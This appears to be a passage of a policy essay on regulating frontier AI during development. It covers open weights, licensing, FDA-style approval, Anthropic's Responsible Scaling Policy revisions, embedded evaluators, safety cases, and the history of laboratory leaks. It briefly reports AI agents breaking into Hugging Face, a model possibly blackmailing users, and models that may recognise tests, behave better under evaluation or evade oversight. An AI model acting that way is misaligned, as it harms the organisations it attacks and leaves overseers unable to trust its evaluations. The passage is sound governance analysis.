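Some of the lost uses would be defensive. Programmers have long had free tools that find security flaws far faster than any person can. Kapoor and Narayanan say these came to be used mainly for defence, because defenders can examine their own systems more closely than attackers can. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face turned to Chinese models to fight off the attack in July. It couldn't use the best American ones because the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities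 as a condition of release.

That example counts against a badly designed release rule more than against rules on development. OpenAI could have contained its agents better without making any model less useful to Hugging Face. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which summarises the debate, also includes a direct reply from supporters of rules on models. They argue that when a model's output is harmful in itself, it is most efficient to deal with the problem once, while developing the model.

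The objection would be much weaker if AI helped attackers more than defenders, which Narayanan and Kapoor now call plausible but not certain for cybersecurity. It would also be weaker if developers could remove a dangerous ability and leave the rest of a model intact. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes attempts to do this, which critics say either damage useful abilities or are easy to undo.

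### Copying and surveillance

Model weights are easy to copy, so it is hard to keep a model scarce. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and that it scored within one generation of the best American models on independent measures. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later. An American licensing requirement for building models would not have prevented this.

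Kapoor and Narayanan infer that a government determined to keep powerful AI scarce would have to take increasingly intrusive steps, first licensing new models, then restricting open-weight ones, and perhaps eventually controlling what researchers can publish or where they can travel. They challenge supporters of strict rules to say where they would stop. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics expects AI policy to eventually resemble fraud prevention more than arms control. Stout (2026) complains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that policymakers are preoccupied with who may build, copy and distribute models.

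Models are easy to copy, which is a strong reason not to rely on keeping them scarce, but developers should still be regulated. Before release, a single company may hold the weights, and a regulator can inspect that company without watching anybody else. Once the weights are public, it is too late to correct a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a delay of a few months, and even that would give hospitals and power companies time to fix their systems.

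Their prediction also depends on training becoming cheap. If the best models still needed enormous data centres that only a few companies could afford, inspectors would know where to look and have little reason to monitor everyone else. A growing gap between those companies' models and the free ones would be evidence against the objection.

Most replies on this point accept the need for resilience but deny that it is enough. The article in Transformer treats it as one of three protections, along with stronger model safeguards and agreed thresholds for open release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, adds that openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

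### Power in a few hands

A licence that costs millions to obtain gives the richest companies an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that licensing would leave a few companies supplying everyone. A flaw in one model could then affect thousands of products at once, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access to models that safety research needs. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour companies that keep their weights secret.

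They also worry about the power that licensing would give officials. They cite the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk as an early sign of this danger.

Anderljung and colleagues, who support licensing, acknowledged that it could concentrate power in a few companies and suggested subsidies for small firms. But this can also happen without rules. Stix and colleagues feared that a handful of people might use an unreleased model to gain great power unobserved. A rule that gave outsiders access to the laboratory would make this harder.

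The strength of the objection depends largely on the type of rule. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals in November 2026 included independent monitors in AI laboratories and emergency shutdowns. Monitors need not reduce the number of laboratories, especially if small ones are exempt. The power to order a shutdown is closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan fear, because officials could use it against a company they disliked. The objection would be weaker if, after several years of licensing, an industry had as many competitors as before and officials had refused licences only for safety reasons.

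### The example of nuclear power

Critics of early regulation often say that fear and strict rules deprived the world of cheap, clean nuclear electricity, and that AI could go the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor more carefully blame a powerful backlash that arose in many countries because people near reactors bore the risk of accidents. Most observers think this backlash severely held the industry back. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that regulators were too strict too soon.

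If accidents rather than strict rules caused the decline in reactor building, the example would favour early caution, because strict rules might prevent the accidents that provoke a backlash. To show that early strict rules caused the decline, a critic would need to find that, among countries with similar public attitudes, those with stricter rules built fewer reactors.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence for that second reading in their September essay, where they note that the public reacted fiercely to the summer's incidents even though the harm was fairly small. An industry that wants to avoid nuclear power's fate might therefore benefit from rules that make such incidents rarer.

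*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two writers with long experience of the nuclear debate, recommends a middle course. They doubt that AI agents act on motives of their own, but they accept that software can do terrible damage without them. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the necessary measures are less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics think.

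## The case for borrowing particular tools rather than a whole regime

Many people who work on AI policy would place duties on developers while they build models, rather than license every training run or wait for release to regulate. They would borrow individual duties from other industries, such as accident reports from laboratories or resident examiners from banking. This appeals to people who accept that a model can hurt outsiders before release but doubt that a government could run an equivalent of the Select Agent Program for AI. The danger is that a tool may work in its original industry only because of something else there, such as an inspector who can shut down a facility.

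### Rules for the company

Someone has to decide who bears these duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed rules that would apply to companies, rather than to models or their uses, once the companies spent enough on AI research. Their sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion a year, a figure they call illustrative, and they would also consider a threshold based on spending on computing power.

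Those who favor borrowing particular tools object to rules aimed at models partly because the dangerous models are hard to identify. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it used more computing power on each answer. The bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

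They also object that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have one model that works well autonomously and a weaker one that knows a lot about biological weapons, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on one released and one unreleased model, so a rule about new models would have covered only part of what OpenAI was doing.

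Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use would work no better. A user can't detect a fault that training left inside a model, and a rule for users makes little sense if the model might blackmail them. Such rules can also burden far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans from companies that used AI in decisions such as hiring, and on their reading a firm might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media. This is a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, although a more carefully written bill could avoid the problem.

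Advocates of supervising AI companies as whole institutions cite banking as a precedent. American regulators approve medicines one by one because a medicine seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as whole institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. An AI company is more like a bank, because its products change constantly and a faulty model can pass on its faults if the company uses it to build or monitor other models.

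If a company split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rules, existing law has ways to treat linked companies as one, and so few companies spend this much that the trick would be obvious. Cheap imitators are a harder problem, because a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover models well behind the best, even if those models could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, but they think society should in that case invest heavily in its defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

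The proposal specifies who would have duties but not what those duties would be. At the mild end, companies would disclose their riskiest activities. At the strict end, the government would oversee them as it oversees nuclear power stations, licensing each site and inspecting it constantly. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors before risky decisions.

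### Permission before the next step

The strictest of these duties is to ask permission. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers whether the system the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to approve medicines would suit frontier AI. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the agency.

Approval regulation can be defined as a combination of two powers: a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The company tests thoroughly because it needs permission, and the results let the regulator make an informed decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

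Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this possible for medicines. Frontier AI meets them only in part.

| What a regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A particular molecule | A model that its maker and its users can keep modifying |
| Known companies | Firms identify themselves when they seek patents and register trials | A few well-known leaders, but cheaper training could add many more |
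| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, counted across many patients | Harms that nobody has seen yet, and models that may behave better when tested |
| A view of the work | Trials that hospitals and outside scientists help to run | Private tests, although large training runs use detectable amounts of computing power |

Few people would bother to steal a failed drug, but an unreleased AI model is worth stealing. This makes AI harder to regulate but strengthens the case for starting early. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need approval for a large training run, or for operating the data centre that holds the model, but they don't settle the question.

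Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, though they could develop. The FDA's own powers grew slowly. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them only after they went on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a medicine worked until 1962. Regulators learned from weaker rules and from better science. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that society may not recover from the worst AI accidents, so it can't count on learning from them. This is a serious weakness in any plan to start with mild rules and tighten them later.

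The FDA's record also shows why it matters whether companies must meet a duty before or after approval. One study followed 85 further trials that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008, and found that they had completed 26 of them five years later. A regulator has the most influence while the company is still waiting for a decision.

A compulsory test without a veto gives up much of that influence. In comments on a proposed framework for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate new models but couldn't block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the strength of the rule would depend on the centre's staffing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says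 government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

### Anthropic's safety levels

The most direct copy of a laboratory rule in AI is voluntary. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It loosely modelled these on biosafety levels. They worked as follows:

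1. Anthropic named an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone to produce a biological weapon.
2. It tested its new models for that ability.
3. If a model had it, Anthropic had to move to the next level, with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.
4. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would hold the model back.

The fourth step gave the levels force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Because it covers training, the commitment applies during development as well as at deployment.

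Part of the plan worked. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including programs that screen questions and answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks. Legislators in California, New York and the EU later drew on these frameworks.

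But Anthropic had left the levels from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. A laboratory that wants to work at BSL-4 can look up what it must build, whereas Anthropic had promised to meet standards that were mostly not yet written.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the policy in several ways:

- Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.
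- It stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead and now specifies them only for the next level of ability.
- It moved the harder safeguards, including protection against theft by foreign states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.
- It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models in internal use if they add significant risk.
- It began to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

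Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also thought that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have cost it a great deal.

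The promise had always been weaker than it sounded, because a footnote in earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same abilities without equivalent safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still felt the company had broken its word.

Anthropic's published log of changes shows that the company acted as its own inspector. In 2024 it found that it had finished some tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it introduced ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that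 this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, it dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. This also removed its duty to write a full argument that it had dealt with the risks.

Each of these decisions may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed them all. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its threshold didn't require one. But a laboratory in the Select Agent Program that finds a rule impractical can't relax it without persuading an official who doesn't share the laboratory's deadlines.

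An outside regulator would also have eased the fear Anthropic cited for dropping the pause, that less careful rivals would overtake it if it stopped. A rule binding all the leading American developers would remove much of that fear, though not the fear of foreign rivals. Williams and Freund support the new version on balance, because they think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They also think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

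Since February, Anthropic has added some oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic still grades much of its own work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it marked a goal as complete in October 2026 after comparing its own system for finding weaknesses with the results of its public reward programme. It may well have met the goal, but it set the target, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

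### Incident reports

A duty to report accidents requires much less of a government than licensing does. The law defines a reportable incident, sets a deadline and names an office to receive the reports. The office can then look for patterns and warn other companies. A report may be the only way outsiders learn of accidents during development.

How much a regulator learns from incident reports depends on which incidents developers must report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, but lawyers disagree about which incidents count. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suspects the unclear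 wording is partly to blame.

Reports about AI are also harder to combine than those in medicine. When thousands of patients take the same drug, a few cases of liver damage form a pattern. Carpenter and Ezell note that developers and users modify AI models in so many ways that an accident with one version may reveal little about another. They expect a reliable reporting system to take considerable time and investment, as it did for drugs.

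### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. The nearest precedent is the bank examiner. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give this access to a team from METR. Anthropic chose evaluators for their expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company. Punto Informatico's Italian news report *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the terms. Six METR employees may see almost everything that Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except users' data, legal material and details of how the models are built. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't forbid publication,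 but it can ask METR to black out information in a few categories agreed beforehand.

Placing evaluators among a company's staff goes further than testing a model before release, because the company would find it hard to hide months of ordinary work from them. The evaluators can also read records of internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise rarely see.

Anthropic's outside assessors still lack an inspector's powers. Anthropic chose them and can end the arrangement. METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose experience in July gives it an unusual reason to be sceptical. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be quicker than building a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

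### Safety cases

A safety case, the developer's own argument that its system is safe enough, would give evaluators something to assess. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries, where it supports decisions about whether to put a system into use. Under the proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers would explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

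Unlike with a checklist, the developer has to make its own argument, and a critic can look for the weakest step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. Its argument about models with harmful aims rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably catch or limit most kinds of harm.

One of the eight is that severe hidden faults running through a whole model are very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and tests of the finished model. None of the four alone supports more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they are fairly independent, so that a mistake in one wouldn't undermine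 the others. A good evaluator would question that independence, because a model that recognises tests might have misled the company more than once. Anthropic lists this ability among the report's limitations.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. The proposal would place a checkpoint in the middle of development, earlier than most drug-style rules for AI would.

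Such a case would be hard to write if it depended on the model's abilities, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think are hardest to determine during training. It could rest more on containment, meaning which computers the model can reach, who is watching it and how quickly they can stop it. A laboratory's safety plan similarly describes the room as well as the microbe.

The proposal leaves open the familiar problem of who approves the safety case. If OpenAI's own managers approve it, the arrangement resembles the early Responsible Scaling Policy. If a government official has to approve it, the arrangement becomes approval regulation for a training run, and the official will need the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell found lacking. An embedded evaluator could supply some of them, especially a view of the company's work.

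### What the rules require before release

By December 2026, several American and European rules applied to AI systems still in development. The table shows what each rule requires developers to do before release and what a regulator can do about a dangerous project.

| Rule | Status | Duties before release | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework; send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; report serious incidents | Fines |
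| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Fines |
| EU AI Act, duties for the riskiest general-purpose models | In force | Assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development; protect the model from theft; report serious incidents | Fines; can seek the withdrawal of a model already on the market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Write a safety framework; give the AI Office a report on the model | As under the Act |
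| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Maintain internal controls and work with outside auditors or evaluators | None |

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model or lets its staff use one. The EU's duties may not cover internal use, as Pistillo noted. The American state laws require a company to have a framework and follow it, but let the company decide most of what it contains. SB 53 requires a company that weakens its framework to publish the new version and explain why, but a change like Anthropic's in February would not need approval.

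Companies have responded by writing separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach and says that some of its practices go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's document contains nothing binding on internal deployment. The companies' strictest promises therefore remain in voluntary policies, which are the easiest for them to change.

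Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the kind of threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors said stricter state laws would survive, though she hadn't yet released the full text.

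Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now proposes a law with a longer list of tools: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the field as a whole. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. But Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to make it very hard for the government to block a company's models, and would override significant parts of state law.

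The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, but the president is still a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a safety framework, but considers the timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. In Utah, for example, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill requiring companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. At a debate that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia objected to a federal proposal to suspend state rules for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

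## Do laboratory accidents reach the public?

Accidents at pathogen laboratories and weapons sites have reached the public repeatedly since the 1950s, and a few affected thousands of people. Most known accidents, though, harmed only the site's own staff or nobody. This record matters because these sites would be a poor precedent for regulating AI before release if their accidents hardly ever hurt people outside.

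### The main leaks since 1977

The last column of the table rates the evidence that the agent came from the site.

| Place and date | Agent | Likely route | Known harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Soviet Union, 1977 | H1N1 influenza | Laboratory accident or vaccine trial | Millions infected | Strong that people released it, weaker that a laboratory leaked |
| Birmingham, England, 1978 | Smallpox | Unknown | 2 infected, 1 of whom died | Strong |
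| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax | Unfiltered exhaust from a military plant | At least 66 deaths | Very strong |
| Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, 2003–04 | SARS virus | Infected laboratory workers | About 13 infected, 1 death | Very strong |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth disease virus | Leaking drains | Herds slaughtered at four sites | Strong |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Brucella bacteria | Poorly disinfected waste from a vaccine factory | 10,528 people infected | Strong |

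Only the 1977 influenza spread around the world. H1N1 influenza had disappeared from people in 1957, but scientists in north-eastern China isolated it again in May or June 1977. It mostly infected people under about 20, who had no immunity. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Flu viruses mutate as they pass from person to person, so a strain that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years should have been quite different. For that reason, *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* traces the outbreak to a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial.

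It is harder to choose between those two. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, published in January 2026, attributes the outbreak to an accident during laboratory work. It also notes that many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a trait of viruses weakened for live vaccines. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, are less sure. They consider a vaccine trial, an accident in weapons research and a deliberate release all reasonable explanations. If the virus came from a vaccine trial, doctors gave it to volunteers on purpose, so the largest outbreak on the list was not a laboratory leak and better containment would not have stopped it.

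Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus but apparently never went in. Natural smallpox had died out the year before, so the virus almost certainly came from the laboratory, but investigators have never agreed on how it reached her. Her mother caught it from her and survived.

The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a secret Soviet weapons plant, though Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In a 1994 *Science* paper, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979 and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant. Livestock had died of anthrax further along the same line, and the wind had blown that way on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not produce such a pattern. The cause of the release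 is less certain, because the account comes largely from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme who later defected. He wrote that workers had taken out a filter for cleaning and, because of a miscommunication, had not replaced it. Manheim and Lewis follow his estimate of more than 100 deaths. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak ended without spreading to other cities.

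SARS does pass between people. In the nine months after the natural epidemic ended in July 2003, researchers caught the virus in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The student infected in Singapore, who was working on a different virus, and the scientist infected at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan did not infect anyone else. In Beijing the virus spread from the laboratory to relatives and other contacts, and the mother of one researcher died. Sources disagree on how many people were infected there. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) counts 11 infections and 747 people exposed. Manheim and Lewis give two infected researchers and either six or 11 other people, depending on the source.

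The last two leaks in the table began with poor maintenance. At Pirbright, two laboratories shared a drainage system, and staff knew that the first stage of disinfection did not kill all the virus. The waste then ran through old, poorly inspected pipes, which an independent review found had very likely leaked. Britain restricted meat exports for months. The factory in Lanzhou had been using expired disinfectant while making an animal vaccine. Brucellosis causes long-lasting fever and joint pain but seldom spreads between people, so the outbreak was limited to those who had breathed in the bacteria. Because the factory was making a familiar product rather than doing research, the Lanzhou leak supports rules for anyone who handles pathogens in bulk.

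Two other incidents show dangers that the table leaves out. In 2004 and 2005 a private company mistakenly put the strain behind the 1957 pandemic in kits that tested whether laboratories could identify flu strains. It sent the kits to more than 6,000 laboratories around the world. Nobody is known to have caught the strain, although many younger people would have had no immunity. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, were a deliberate attack. American investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory. Background checks and tighter control of samples might have stopped him, but better ventilation would not have.

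### Accidents at nuclear weapons sites

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, two physicists died after accidents with the same ball of plutonium. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around it when he dropped one and set off a brief chain reaction. He died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold the gap open, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. Seven other people in the room received smaller doses of radiation, but the accidents harmed nobody outside the laboratory.

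The two big accidents of 1957 reached the public. Radioactive iodine from the reactor fire at Windscale settled on pasture, and the British government had farmers across about 500 square kilometres pour away their milk for several weeks. Nobody died at the time. Researchers later estimated from the likely doses that the fallout would cause about 240 cancers. They relied on doses because doctors can't tell these cancers from any others.

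On 29 September 1957 the cooling failed on a tank of liquid waste at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, and the tank exploded. Radioactive material fell on a strip of land roughly 300 kilometres long. Soviet officials evacuated about 10,000 people over the next two years and didn't acknowledge the accident until 1989. Scientists have mapped the contamination well but can only roughly estimate the number of deaths.

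Both accidents are good evidence that a weapons programme can harm the public while it is still producing material or storing waste. They are weaker evidence for comparisons that depend on a hazard spreading by itself, because fallout doesn't.

### How often do accidents happen?

Famous cases can't show how common leaks are, because people remember the worst ones. Blacksell and colleagues tried to list every published case from 2000 to 2021. They searched a database of medical papers, two collections of biosafety reports and a disease-alert service, in English, Chinese and German. They separated laboratory-acquired infections, where someone catches a disease through laboratory work, from escapes, where a pathogen accidentally gets past its containment.

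Researchers found 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal. Half involved one type of salmonella, and one American outbreak among students and laboratory staff accounted for 109 cases. About 69 per cent of the infections came from procedural mistakes, such as wearing the wrong protective equipment.

Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes. In four, the pathogen never left the building. Only three, in Beijing, Lanzhou and India, are known to have infected people outside the site. In the Indian incident, a laboratory strain of polio turned up in eight or ten children. The researchers found no infection figures for several of the other escapes, so three is a minimum. The salmonella outbreak also reached children who lived with laboratory workers or students, but Blacksell and colleagues counted those cases as laboratory infections because the reports didn't separate them.

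*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counted 712 infections in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024, many more than the same group's earlier search. The higher total doesn't show that laboratories have become more dangerous, because the newer search covered three more years and drew on more reports.

Manheim and Lewis looked for the most serious incidents. They included only pathogens that someone could use as a weapon, or that need similar safeguards, and left out infections that staff caught while treating patients or diagnosing natural disease. They searched earlier lists, news articles and government records, and found 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016, including deliberate attacks. They say their search wasn't systematic. Their list also classes smallpox, a virus, as a bacterium, and has two entries for foot-and-mouth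 disease at the same American site in 1978 that may describe one event. These errors hardly affect their main conclusion that the true number must be much higher than 71.

Good evidence supports that conclusion. Many of the incidents on the list came to light only because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested records from American universities between 2003 and 2006. The US biological weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, but researchers published that total only in 2004. Belgian officials ran an anonymous survey of laboratory workers covering 2007 to 2012 and found between 74 and 95 infections that had never become public and three that had.

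People have reasons to keep quiet about laboratory accidents. A technician may expect blame, a laboratory may lose its funding, and a government may face embarrassment abroad. Some workers never learn that they were infected, and Manheim and Lewis mention infections that were found only through routine blood tests. Of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, 238 were in the United States. This is probably because Americans do a lot of research and journalists can easily get the records, rather than because Americans are unusually careless.

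To calculate an accident rate, researchers would need to know how many people work with each pathogen and for how long, as well as having a complete list of accidents. Nobody knows exactly how many BSL-3 laboratories exist worldwide, although the number is in the thousands.

The closest thing to an infection rate comes from US data on select agents, a government list of regulated pathogens and toxins. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that laboratories notified the government of 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and nobody died or passed the disease on. About 10,600 people had permission to work with the agents in 2010, which suggests roughly one reported infection a year for every 7,000 of them. That figure doesn't account for how often each person handled the agents, and it leaves out unreported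 infections and pathogens not on the list.

Canada has better data because it requires licensed laboratories to report incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events between 2016 and 2022, including 361 in which someone was definitely exposed, and calculates how often incidents occurred. Few exposures led to illness. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that caused infections, six of them with salmonella or *E. coli*. Mandatory reporting can alert a government to minor accidents before a serious one happens, but it depends on staff noticing and admitting mistakes.

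### The origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 has killed millions of people, and nobody has established how it began. If it came from a laboratory, it would be by far the deadliest laboratory accident in history. An animal origin would leave the record of leaks roughly as the lists describe it.

One account is that the virus passed naturally from an animal to a person, either directly from a bat or through another species. The other is that the first infection resulted from research, perhaps when a scientist caught the virus while collecting samples or when safety precautions failed in a laboratory. A leak would not necessarily mean that anyone had altered the virus.

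Most virologists who study the origin of Covid-19 favour an animal source. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) summarises their main evidence. Two studies published in *Science* in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. A 2024 study in *Cell* found that the virus and wild animals able to catch it had been in the same part of the market. Michael Worobey, a biologist who worked on these studies, put the chance that the cases clustered there by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. This estimate depends on the list of early cases, and supporters of the laboratory theory object that the Chinese government's data were incomplete. No one has found an infected animal from the market.

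Supporters of the laboratory theory point out that the outbreak began in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collects and experiments on bat coronaviruses. According to Al Jazeera's Arabic-language report *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا*, US intelligence agencies said in a declassified 2023 assessment that some of the institute's researchers may not always have taken adequate precautions. But the agencies found no direct evidence of a particular accident, or that the institute had held the virus or a close enough ancestor before the pandemic. Almost all of them thought the virus had not been genetically engineered, and all thought it had not been developed as a weapon.

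In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group of 27 experts reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested COVID-19 had an animal origin. The group said it had not received much of the information it needed, and WHO (2025) kept both an animal and a laboratory origin open. According to WHO's head, quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, China has withheld hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, and information about work and safety in the city's laboratories. He added that neither WHO nor its experts had seen other governments' intelligence reports. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members again wrote that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

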